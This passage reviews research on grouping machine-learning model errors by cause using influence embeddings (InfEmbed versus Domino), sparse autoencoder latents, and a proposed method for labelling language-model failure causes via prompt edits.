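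The closest direct comparison mostly concerns classifiers of images and medical data. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, want to group errors that are "wrong for the same reason", by which they mean that the same training examples influenced them. The influence of training example $z'$ on test example $z$ is an estimate of how the loss on $z$ would change if someone removed $z'$ and retrained the model:

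$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\mathsf{T}}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The two gradients are the same kind that Michaud and colleagues compared. The matrix $H$ describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters change, and its inverse adjusts for some parameter changes affecting the loss much more than others. The InfEmbed method compresses the influences on each test example into a short list of numbers, usually 100, and clusters the lists with k-means.

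They compared InfEmbed with Domino on models with planted errors. Domino clusters general-purpose embeddings of the inputs, so it groups errors largely by what the inputs look like. The score is again the share of a cluster's ten best-fitting inputs that belong to the planted slice. Each cell gives Domino's score first and InfEmbed's second:

| Type of data | Rare type of input | Misleading correlation | Wrong training labels |
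|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 0.40, 0.65 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.67 |
| Medical images | 0.39, 0.57 | 0.60, 0.62 | 0.58, 0.73 |
| Medical time series | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.55, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.81 |

InfEmbed scores higher in eight of the nine cases, averaging 0.65 against 0.56. This is evidence that information from inside a model can be better than the inputs for grouping errors by cause. But the two methods also use different clustering algorithms, so some of the gain may not come from the influences. The score also doesn't penalize over-splitting. On a second benchmark, which uses synthetic images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses and Domino found 64%, but 15% of the weaknesses InfEmbed reported were false, compared with 7% for Domino.

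The kind of internal evidence also matters. Embeddings from the classifier's final layer did worse than general-purpose ones in Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on photos. Gradients also reflect how the model would have to change to correct an error.

One of InfEmbed's groups contained mistakes on photos of vine snakes and of analogue clocks, which few people would have put together. The training images that most harmed the model's predictions on both contained clock hands, which the model apparently confuses with thin snakes. Wang and colleagues didn't remove those images and retrain the model, so the explanation is untested. Applying the method to agents would be even harder than clustering by gradient alone, because it also needs the training data.

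*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) clustered texts both by autoencoder latents and by ordinary embeddings. On chatbot conversations and a large general collection of text, the two kinds of clusters were about equally accurate. On tweets labelled by sentiment or emotion, neither matched the labels well. The paper suggests that an autoencoder with many latents for sadness and few for surprise may separate kinds of sadness instead of separating sadness from surprise. An autoencoder could similarly split one cause of failure into several groups, but the paper didn't test this on failures with labelled causes.

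A search found no study that clusters the same language-model failures by text and by internal activity and scores both sets of clusters against known causes. CHIVE's prompt edits could provide the cause labels. A developer could collect many cases of one kind of failure, such as misdescribed code, find which edits stop each case, and label cases stopped by the same edit as sharing a cause. At about $1.90 per investigation, labelling 1,000 failures would cost roughly $1,900, not counting the cost of running the model under study. The developer could then cluster the transcripts and the internal records separately and compare the purity and inverse purity of the two sets of clusters.
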